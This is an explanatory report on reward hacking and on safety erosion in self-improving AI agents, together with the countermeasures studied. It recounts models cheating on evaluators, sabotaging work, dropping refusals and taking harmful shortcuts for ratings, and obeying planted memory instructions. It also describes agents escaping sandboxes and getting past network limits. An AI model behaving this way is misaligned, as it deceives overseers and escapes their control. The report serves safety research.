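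Training can teach a model how to cheat without making it more inclined to do so. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others. After training, models in the Qwen family used the unfamiliar exploits more often only when the researchers explicitly asked them to hack. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used them more often whether or not anyone asked, as if they had also become more inclined to cheat.

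In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat in training can also misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model knowledge of certain hacks, either through its prompt or by training it on invented documents. The model then practised on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training and learned to hack them. Afterwards it also misbehaved on unrelated tests, including by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

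Anthropic found three remedies that worked: preventing the hacking, making the model's safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting. The idea behind inoculation prompting is that a model with permission to hack can learn the hack without also learning to break rules.

Outsiders can't rerun this study because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce its findings at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo family and two from GPT-OSS. They trained the models on programming problems and deliberately left three weaknesses in how solutions were checked.

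In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway in most of the training settings. In the other version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the hacks, and the prompt did not mention the hacks. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Broader misbehaviour was much less consistent. The four Olmo runs that used documents scored 5.7% to 12.8% for overall misalignment. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the models framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of cases. Control models went through the same reinforcement learning with the weaknesses removed. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its control. The smaller one also scored higher than its control, but that control had become more misaligned too, so hacking may explain less of the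 result.

Two other findings make it less clear that hacking causes wider misbehaviour. The invented documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to hack but became significantly less misaligned. They did only two training runs per model in the document experiments, and for most results they hand-picked a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked. The reproduction supports the claim that models readily learn to hack a weak checker. How often this leads to worse behaviour elsewhere seems to depend on the model and the training in ways nobody can yet predict.

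*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a related remedy did not prevent wider misalignment. Researchers first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents to teach it that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then practised on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a correct program would fail and a cheat could pass. Inoculation prompting may therefore depend on giving permission at the moment of practice, and training on documents beforehand may not be a substitute.

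### One model with three scores

Cheating can also make it impossible to say how capable an agent is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR reports results as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using forbidden strategies. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

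| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's three estimates come from the same set of attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which could underrate a model that would have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

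METR relied on other evidence to judge the model, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's software abilities were not far beyond those of other leading systems. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

METR was measuring a finished model, and people could examine its attempts before deciding how to count them. In an automatic practice cycle, an evaluator scores thousands of attempts without human review. If it scores cheating as success, the next version of the agent learns from the cheating. METR also warns that further training could make models better at evading the monitoring that now catches their misbehaviour.

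### How far better tests help

The usual remedy is for developers to choose tasks with checkable answers, hide some of the tests and repair the evaluator when they find a fault. Hidden tests immediately exposed the fake compiler in SpecBench, for example, but a program can detect failure more easily than it can supply a better solution.

Zhao and colleagues gave the agents more demanding visible tests, including some that combined features. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Better tests help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to, but not one that can't do the work and can still find a way to pass. More searching did not reliably close the gap either. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none eliminated them.

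Hidden tests can also share the weaknesses of the visible ones. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* gives the example of agents that learned to guess the most frequent answer in a set of mathematics questions. This shortcut also worked on the held-out questions, because they had the same bias. A separate test set protects against memorising answers, but only a different kind of test will expose a flaw that both sets share.

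Asking the agent to check itself gives mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested a short self-critique, triggered at random or after a suspicious jump in the score. The self-critique reduced hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, and increased hacking in some settings.

AIDE², a self-rewriting agent from the company Weco AI, provides the best evidence that a cycle with hidden scores can reduce hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the system proposed 99 rewrites of its code over eight days. Each version could see only public scores while it worked on a task. The system then graded the versions on private data and kept only those that beat the best grade so far, seven in all.

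The researchers tested the agents on graphics-processor programs, a type of task not used in the selection. An agent tried to make a small program faster in isolation, and the researchers then measured how much of the gain remained when they used the program to train a neural network. The private grade did not measure reward hacking. Of 38 cases for each agent, the researchers classified 55% as reward hacking for the original agent, 32% for the final one, and 39% for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

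This decline contradicts any claim that repeated self-improvement must increase cheating. But the evidence comes from a company's study of its own system, the sample was small, and the rate was still close to a third at the end. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the decline. One rewrite added a standing reminder that hidden data would determine the score. Another added a rule against choosing lucky high scores, but the rule never changed a choice in the held-out runs. The system also repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have tried to exploit.

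The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates how much selection may inflate a winner's score. Its best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 programming tasks used to compare versions, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The original agent, which had not been selected for its score, solved 14.0% and 14.2%, so about two thirds of the apparent gain remained on the full benchmark. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain a drop of this size, though selection would also produce a drop.

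AIDE²'s final agent matched or beat the human-engineered agent on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in choosing it. In most cycles, running such a test after every update is impractical. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can make the system accept a worse agent, and every later rewrite then starts from that agent's code.

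## How safe behaviour can erode as an agent learns from itself

An agent can become less safe even when it does honest work and the evaluator scores that work correctly. Suppose a coding agent practises on 100 harmless tasks, four of which sound alarming, such as an instruction to kill a child process (a program started by another program). A version that refuses anything that sounds alarming can score at most 96, while a version that never refuses can score 100. Because none of the tasks is harmful, no version loses points for being too willing, and a cycle that keeps the highest scorer will favour the version without refusals. If all 100 tasks sounded harmless, the two versions could tie, and the refusals might disappear by chance without affecting any score.

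Safe behaviour can erode without an attacker or a harmful goal. Shao and colleagues looked for such misevolution in agents that altered their weights, memory, tools or workflow. In most of their experiments, they tested how a system handled harmful tasks after it had got better at ordinary ones.

### Refusals lost in training

Absolute-Zero is a training method in which one language model writes coding problems and then solves them, without human examples. A program runs the code to check the answers. Shao and colleagues compared four models trained this way with the original models. HarmBench and SALAD-Bench contain harmful requests of many kinds, and RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious software. The table gives percentages before and after self-training.

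| Model | Safe responses, HarmBench | Safe responses, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Most of the declines were modest, but refusals to write malicious software almost disappeared. The smaller coding model went from refusing about 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. The models had practised answering every programming problem with a program, and these requests most resemble that practice. This may explain the larger drop, although the experiment didn't test it.

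To see when the decline happened, the researchers repeated the training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout, with no single bad update that a developer could have found and reversed.

It is less clear that self-improvement itself caused the decline. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning unintentionally weakened a model's safety, so a control model trained on coding problems chosen by people might have declined just as much. The Absolute-Zero models also started from base models, which generally haven't yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, so they had less refusal behaviour to lose. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to refuse also became less safe after practising on planning tasks in environments that a language model had generated.

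The researchers found more specific losses of safe behaviour in SEAgent, which operates a computer by mouse and keyboard and trains on increasingly difficult tasks set by another model. The trained agent no longer refused some harmful instructions that the original agent had refused, and it no longer avoided clicking on phishing sites. For example, when a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media, the trained agent opened an image editor and began the task.

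Across 140 tests, the share in which SEAgent completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% after. It rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in tests involving CAPTCHAs. The overall rise is better evidence than the change in any single category, because the tests cover ten types of risk, with only a few cases each, and the percentages imply that the number of scored tests differed before and after training.

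### A memory full of finished tasks

A model can refuse less often even if its weights stay the same. SE-Agent, a different system despite the similar name, gets better at repairing software by drawing strategies from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of practice on 50 repair problems. They then put the resulting strategies in the model's prompt and gave it the 160 requests for malicious software.

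The refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, or from 159 requests to 87. The share of harmful requests that the agent carried out, which researchers call the attack success rate even when nobody is attacking, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, or from one request to 33. In the remaining 40 responses, the agent neither refused nor fully carried out the request, which could mean it wrote incomplete or irrelevant code.

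The prompt changed in other ways when the lessons were added. The original contained only a statement that the model was a helpful coding assistant. The later one added an instruction to use strategies from previous successful tasks to complete the current one, and it was much longer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effects of that instruction and the additional text.

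### Shortcuts that once earned good ratings

Memory can also teach an agent to please people in ways that work against their interests. In the refund example from earlier, the agent's memory links refunds with high ratings. In one test prompt, the customer only asks about the exchange policy, but the agent may respond with a refund. In a medical example, a user reports being shot and needs an ambulance, but an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose memory associates reassurance with success, offers reassurance and suggests deep breathing.

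Shao and colleagues call this *deployment-time reward hacking*, because the agent learns to pursue high ratings while in use rather than in training. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each came with a memory of six made-up past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful, and the prompt also listed how often each action had succeeded. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. The average for the seven models tested was 71.8%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro taking the shortcut most often and GPT-5 least often. Without the memory, the researchers counted no unsafe responses from any model.

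People wrote the memories to make the shortcut look good, so these numbers measure how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often an agent would build one itself. The published service prompt also counted an interaction as successful if customer satisfaction reached 90, so the agent had been told to seek high ratings.

The zero for agents without memory is less informative than it looks, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was asked whether the agent's memory had led it to an inappropriate decision. An agent with no memory could hardly fail that test. A human judge also assessed the responses, which gives some protection against the model's mistakes but doesn't remove the bias in the question.

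In the same study, one agent built its own memory over 100 simulated customer conversations and was tested on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. One conversation was enough to change its behaviour, whereas the Absolute-Zero models became less safe gradually during self-training.

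This test is more realistic than the hand-written cases, but it followed only one agent, and language models played the customers and gave the ratings. The rating prompt printed in the paper comes from a sales scenario in which only an agent that lies about what a drone can do gets a high score. If the refund simulation also had a customer who rewarded bad behaviour, the agent learned what that customer rewarded. Real customers like refunds, so the problem is plausible, but the speed of the collapse may depend on how the researchers set up the ratings.

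### Unsafe tools and a workflow that removed refusals

An agent that writes tools for itself may later use them where they aren't safe. In one test, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive file and could save the tool it wrote to do so. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain file paths leading outside the intended folder. A tool that doesn't check these paths could let the archive overwrite system files.

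Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks like this, each based on a different security weakness, and tested eight models. The average rate of unsafe tool creation and reuse was 65.5%. The paper's introduction cites over 76%, but that was the result for the worst model, GPT-4o. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool unsafely.

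A tool that is adequate for one job can also be harmful in another. In one case, an agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then later reused it to prepare medical records for a commercial team. The program left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient when combined with other data. The wording of the second request encouraged this mistake, because it mentioned a tight deadline and urged the agent to use its existing capabilities.

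The other tool test measured whether agents notice malicious code in software from the internet. The researchers hid such code in copies of eight popular projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each one into a tool. The best model refused 7.28% of the time, and GPT-4o refused 0.27% of the time.

The instructions make this result look worse than it is. The models were told to rely mainly on the project's description and to use the code only for reference, and they refused far more often when asked to check for safety. They also had not learned anything beforehand, so the test shows a weakness that a self-improving agent would start with, but it doesn't show whether self-improvement makes that weakness worse.

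For workflows, the researchers used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise a model's steps. The initial workflow had a single step that generated an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless coding problems, the workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. Refusals of requests for malicious software fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

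Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If the combining step picks any program over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three answers are refusals. If each answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time and the answers are independent, the probability of that is 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The answers are probably not fully independent, because some requests are more obviously harmful than others, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking change can remove most refusals without changing the model. The combining step also favoured more detailed answers. In one case, it picked code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message saying it had.

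### Is it the lessons or the longer prompt?

A long prompt can distract a model from its safety instructions, whatever the extra text contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Using AWM and ReasoningBank, both described earlier, they gave seven models memories built only from harmless web or household tasks, then tested the agents on harmful tasks. With AWM, attack success rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks.

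For five of the models, the researchers also replaced ReasoningBank's lessons with more detailed system instructions of the same length. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on BrowserART, which tests web agents, and SafeAgentBench, which tests household agents.

| Model | Web: no memory | Web: lessons | Web: longer instructions | Household: no memory | Household: lessons | Household: longer instructions |
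|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

The longer instructions had little effect, so prompt length alone can't explain the decline. This is the best control in this group of studies, but it doesn't show which property of the lessons causes the decline. An earlier study by much of the same team found that agents sometimes kept their success rate when irrelevant remarks replaced the lessons. Making the same substitution here would show whether the decline comes from the lessons' advice or merely from having a section about past successes in the prompt.

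Zhao and colleagues read cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the memory held a lesson about how to carry out a task, and the agent applied it to a request it should have refused. For instance, a lesson about lighting something at home is useful for cooking but dangerous when the request is to start a fire. Lessons drawn from completed tasks rarely cover when to refuse, because the agent had no reason to refuse those tasks.

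In other cases, the memory made the agent more competent. Without it, the agent had tried to do the harmful task but produced output in the wrong format, which the benchmark counted as safe. This accounted for at most 17.4% of the cases on the web benchmark and 17.9% to 38.9% on the household one. Part of the measured loss of safety therefore comes from harmful attempts that used to fail and now succeed, although the agent becomes more dangerous either way.

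GPT-4o also behaved unsafely more often when the researchers gave it more lessons from memory at each step. In tests that updated the memory continuously, the success rate of attacks rose early and stayed above its starting level. In some of these runs, safety was still declining after more than 800 steps.

The researchers then added experience from 50 harmful tasks. Records of carrying out those tasks made GPT-4o less safe, while records of refusing them limited the decline in safety. But the agent with refusals in its memory also completed fewer harmless tasks. It seems to have learned a general tendency to refuse, much as the other agents had learned one to act.

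### Newer models and different results

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests of memory and tools on 11 newer models. They again used 40 constructed cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also led the original study, and the two teams overlap, so it is not an independent replication. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses, calculated from the results for each model.

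| Type of case | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 |

Newer models are also affected. Ten of the 11 responded unsafely in at least 90% of the customer-service cases with memory, and GPT-5.2 went from 0% without memory to 100% with it. In sales, the same ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without memory. Shao and colleagues had counted no unsafe responses without memory, so the baseline evidently depends on the models or on how the researchers run and judge the test. Each model's results also come from only ten cases per field.

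Claude Sonnet 4.5, run with extended reasoning, gave no unsafe responses with or without memory. This is the clearest case of a model whose safety did not decline, but it doesn't show that the model is safe with every kind of memory. Zhao and colleagues, who don't mention extended reasoning, found that attacks on the same model succeeded three to nine percentage points more often when it drew on past experience. Resisting a bad sales tactic and refusing a harmful web task may be different skills.

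In the tool tests, the 11 models created and reused tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. Liu and colleagues give the rate before self-improvement as zero, but their measure counts a case only if the agent reuses a stored tool, so an agent without stored tools can't fail. The test therefore doesn't show whether an agent that wrote new code each time would have been safer.

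The report also describes an experiment in which self-modification seemed to help. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that keeps its basic instructions in a file it can edit. For 48 hours, researchers let OpenClaw agents read and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and some of them rewrote their own instructions. The researchers then gave four models one of the rewritten files and exposed each to 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B, and from 1 to 0 for MiniMax-M2.1.

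The likely reason is that the agents had been reading Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. An agent can pick up caution as well as carelessness from its surroundings. But all four results come from a single edited file, and two of them reflect a difference of only one attack. A forum with less discussion of security might have led to a different file.

Later studies suggest that lessons do harm when an agent applies them too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later acts on high-stakes tasks without checking. Likewise, a request to be kind leads an agent to approve incorrect work. Each request was reasonable when the user made it, but the stored version left out the conditions that made it so. On ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, memory led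 stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models to cheat more. The study tested mostly one model family, in fairly short scenarios built to bring out harm, so it doesn't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary performance. An agent wrote a lesson after each task, and the researchers compared its behaviour with and without that lesson. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but made performance worse on tasks just outside their proper scope. Broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones. The errors also accumulated when the agent kept every lesson that improved its performance on the original task, which is the obvious rule for a system that judges lessons by success.

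A user's mistaken opinion can become a lasting rule in the same way. According to *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), once an agent has rewritten a user's claim as guidance for itself, the claim becomes harder to control, and the agent applies it even to unrelated subjects. An agent that saves a user's mistake, instead of only agreeing with it once, may repeat it in every later session.

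### Instructions planted on purpose

An attacker can exploit the same trust in stored notes, usually through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. An ordinary injection works only while the agent is reading that material, but one saved to the agent's memory can come back in later sessions.

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that keep notes in plain text files. They placed an instruction in the files that, if followed, would make the agent do one of three things: expose a secret key, install software with known security flaws, or promote a particular credit card. They then gave the agent a normal task to see whether it obeyed. A longer version added an unrelated session and then another test.

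The table gives results from the longer version, averaged over the three instructions with ten trials of each.

| Model | Tests in which the agent obeyed | Trials in which the instruction was still on file at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Opus 4.7 obeyed less often than most of the others but left the instruction in place most often. It recognised the credit-card rule as an attack, ignored it, warned the user and asked for permission to delete it. Asking before editing a user's files is sensible, but a weaker model might open the same files in the next session. GPT-5.2's low score is also misleading. It never installed the flawed software, but it treated the instruction to install it as legitimate. In one case it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the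 workspace and told the user to carry it out.

An agent's own work can also make a planted instruction more convincing. Haiku 4.5 obeyed the instruction to expose the key in 60% of first tests and 100% of second ones. By the second test, the project contained a file of harmful code that the agent had written in the first session, so the instruction looked like normal practice. But ten trials leave a lot of room for chance. In the single-session version, Haiku obeyed the same instruction 80% of the time, although nothing relevant had changed. Even zero in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of about one in four.

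Gadgil and colleagues tried to use outside content to make agents overwrite their own memory files, and did not easily succeed. This is somewhat reassuring, but they tried it only in an initial exploration, and their main experiments began with the malicious instruction already in place. An attacker also may not need the agent to overwrite its own memory. People share ready-made instruction files for coding agents in public repositories, and a user who copies one gives the agent any malicious instructions it contains.

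## Checks on an agent that changes between attempts

Most safety testing examines a finished system, but an agent that learns between attempts keeps changing, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Developers can also check the environment where the agent practises, the evaluator, what the agent saves, and each new version before redeploying it. Shao and colleagues recommend several of these checks to developers and describe them as necessary but not sufficient.

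### Sealing the practice environment

During practice, an agent tries actions that nobody has approved in advance. In a sealed environment, which has no connection to outside systems, a bad attempt damages only a copy that the developer can reset. The seal also protects the record of attempts that the agent learns from. If an agent can fetch an answer from outside, the evaluator may score the attempt as a success, and the next version will learn to fetch answers.

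Leading developers had trouble keeping their environments sealed in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models got out. The test environments had faulty network settings, and two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them.

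On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past network limits during a training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* summarises the company's report. The agent had to find information about the writer of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it discovered that the address lookup service could still reach the live internet, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

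These incidents show that a capable agent trying to finish a task can find gaps its developers didn't know about, and repeated practice gives it more chances to find one. They do not show that learning from past attempts caused the behaviour. The July models were taking a test, and the September report describes what one agent did within one task. Earlier training had presumably shaped that agent, but the report doesn't separate the effect of that training from the model's general ability.

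A seal therefore needs an alarm and a way to stop the agent. In September the alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under OpenAI's own rule, teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, even if the individual research job has no shutdown mechanism, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

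OpenAI also had teams of its agents attack the rebuilt environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

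Even perfect isolation has no effect on what an agent learns inside its environment. While solving harmless coding problems, the Absolute-Zero models lost most of their refusals to write malicious software, and this required no contact with anything outside.

### Protecting the evaluator and the records

An agent that can edit its evaluator can give itself a perfect score. Running the evaluator on a separate system, where the agent has no permission to change files, prevents this but doesn't protect the evidence the evaluator uses. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent could not see the checking code, but it got a perfect score by removing log entries that the check relied on.

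OpenAI proposed protections in guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. One is to keep records of agents' activity in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards. This stops an agent from deleting a record, but an agent whose own code writes the log can still leave something out, so the environment has to write the log instead.

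The guidelines also recommend that automated graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, but not be given the model's written reasoning. If a grader takes points off whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can raise its score by cheating without mentioning it, and people lose a useful warning.

A protected evaluator can still be wrong, and even a correct penalty may not prevent the behaviour it targets. OpenAI says its reward signal already penalised the kind of behaviour that occurred on 20 September.

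### Keeping test tasks hidden

Hidden tasks catch an agent that has memorised its practice tasks, but not one that exploits a weakness found in both the hidden and practice tasks. They also have to stay hidden, and the September incident shows how difficult this is. Before looking for a way onto the internet, the agent guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. It found the benchmark's questions and scoring program in its stored copy of the web and searched the decoded questions for the answer. The search didn't help, but it could have if the agent's task had been among those questions.

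Choosing every cycle's winner on the same hidden tasks makes scores on those tasks less reliable, because selection favors agents that happen to suit them. Developers therefore need a separate set of tasks that they use only for occasional audits.

### Reviewing what the agent saves

A reviewer can read a new note or tool before the agent uses it. For tools, Shao and colleagues propose that a program first scan the code for known weaknesses. A language model would then check the tool again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting. The second check is meant to catch cases like the program that removed names from customer data but left patients identifiable. They did not test this proposal. They also recommend that a person review any attempt by the agent to change its basic goals or safety rules.

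They did test a simpler measure for software from the internet, an instruction telling the model to assess a project's safety and refuse it if it seemed unsafe. Refusals of projects with hidden malicious code rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. The test included no safe projects, so it doesn't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject safe software.

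Review is much less useful when the agent learns by changing its weights. One Absolute-Zero model practiced only on ordinary coding tasks, so its practice data contained nothing explicitly harmful for a reviewer to remove. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions from that practice, its rate of safe responses on HarmBench was 52.25%, even lower than the 63.5% after the usual reinforcement learning.

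### How much safety the tested fixes restored

Shao and colleagues also tried to repair agents that had already become less safe. They used a different fix for each part of the agent:

- **Model.** They trained the smaller Absolute-Zero base model on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen to teach safety.
- **Memory.** They told SE-Agent, the coding agent with lessons in its prompt, that its memories were for reference only and that it had to make its own decision.
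- **Workflow.** They told the step that combines three answers to avoid unsafe ones.

The table gives the percentage of safe responses on HarmBench for the model, and the percentage of refusals to write malicious software for the other two. The last column is the share of the lost percentage points that the fix recovered.

| Part repaired | Before self-improvement | After | With the fix | Loss recovered |
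|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 | 72% |
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 28% |
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 24% |

None of the fixes restored safety to its original level. The model that came closest had also lost the least. It responded safely to 256 of 400 harmful requests at first, 238 after self-training and 251 after the fix. The fix needed outside data and more computation. The researchers applied it only once, after self-training had ended, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would last through further self-training.

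The memory instruction reduced the share of harmful requests that SE-Agent carried out from 20.6% to 13.1%, but the share was only 0.6% before the agent had any lessons. In the tests with misleading records of customer ratings, the instruction reduced unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. It did not measurably worsen ordinary work, since the agent solved 60% of 50 software problems with or without it. Developers using this kind of memory have little reason to omit the instruction, but most of the unsafe behavior remains when they include it.

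The workflow fix reduced the share of malicious requests that the system carried out only from 83.1% to 77.5%. Changing the rule for combining answers might do more. If the three answers were independent and each had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, a system that refused whenever at least one answer was a refusal would refuse about 74% of these requests, but it would also refuse more harmless ones. A developer could add such a rule only after seeing the workflow that the search produced, a difficulty that generally applies to repairing automatically generated workflows.

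### Rules for promoting a memory

A system can also demand evidence before a memory becomes something the agent acts on. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, describe a method named MSCE that does this without retraining the model:

1. The system saves each step of an attempt and later gives it a value. The value depends on the final feedback and on how informative the agent's reflection on that step was.
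2. When similar valuable steps appear in enough separate attempts, a language model turns them into a general procedure.
3. The system estimates the procedure's gain by comparing the average value of the steps linked to it with that of other steps.
4. The procedure can become a *skill*, which the agent can call directly, if it has supporting records, its gain is above a threshold, and recent attempts fit it without a major rewrite. Records of failures help to set limits on when the skill applies.
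5. An ordinary program checks the draft. It rejects skills that cite records outside the supporting evidence or use tools that don't appear in those records.

After promotion, the system tracks the skill's reliability as

η = (successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

A new skill starts with a score of 0.5. Nine successes in nine uses raise it to about 0.91, and one failure after that lowers it to 0.83. A user's correction also lowers the score. Skills with low scores go on probation or into an archive.

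These rules should catch lucky successes, invented evidence and skills that stop working, but they might not catch the agent that learned to offer refunds. If attempts with a refund average 0.9 in customer satisfaction and other attempts average 0.6, the refund procedure has a gain of roughly 0.3. It would also have many genuine records and a high success rate, so it could pass every check and become a skill.

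Tang and colleagues note that the final feedback can include safety, but someone has to add it. Their main results measure task success and cost. MSCE had or tied for the best success rate in all five kinds of task they tested. In software engineering, it succeeded in 53.85% of tasks, compared with 38.46% without memory. This is evidence that the checks make an agent more reliable, but not that they make it safer. The reliability score doesn't measure safety either, because a skill can succeed every time at something the agent should have refused to do.

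### Testing each version before it goes back to work

Safety tests before redeployment can catch harmful changes that earlier checks missed, but passing a small number of them is weak evidence of safety. An agent that fails 3% of safety tests still has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 independent tests. Detecting a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 tests, and a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000.

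Repeating the cycle makes a mistaken pass more likely. If each of ten cycles produces a new version with a 3% failure rate, and each version faces 100 fresh tests, the chance that at least one version passes all 100 is about 39%. The next cycle then builds on that version.

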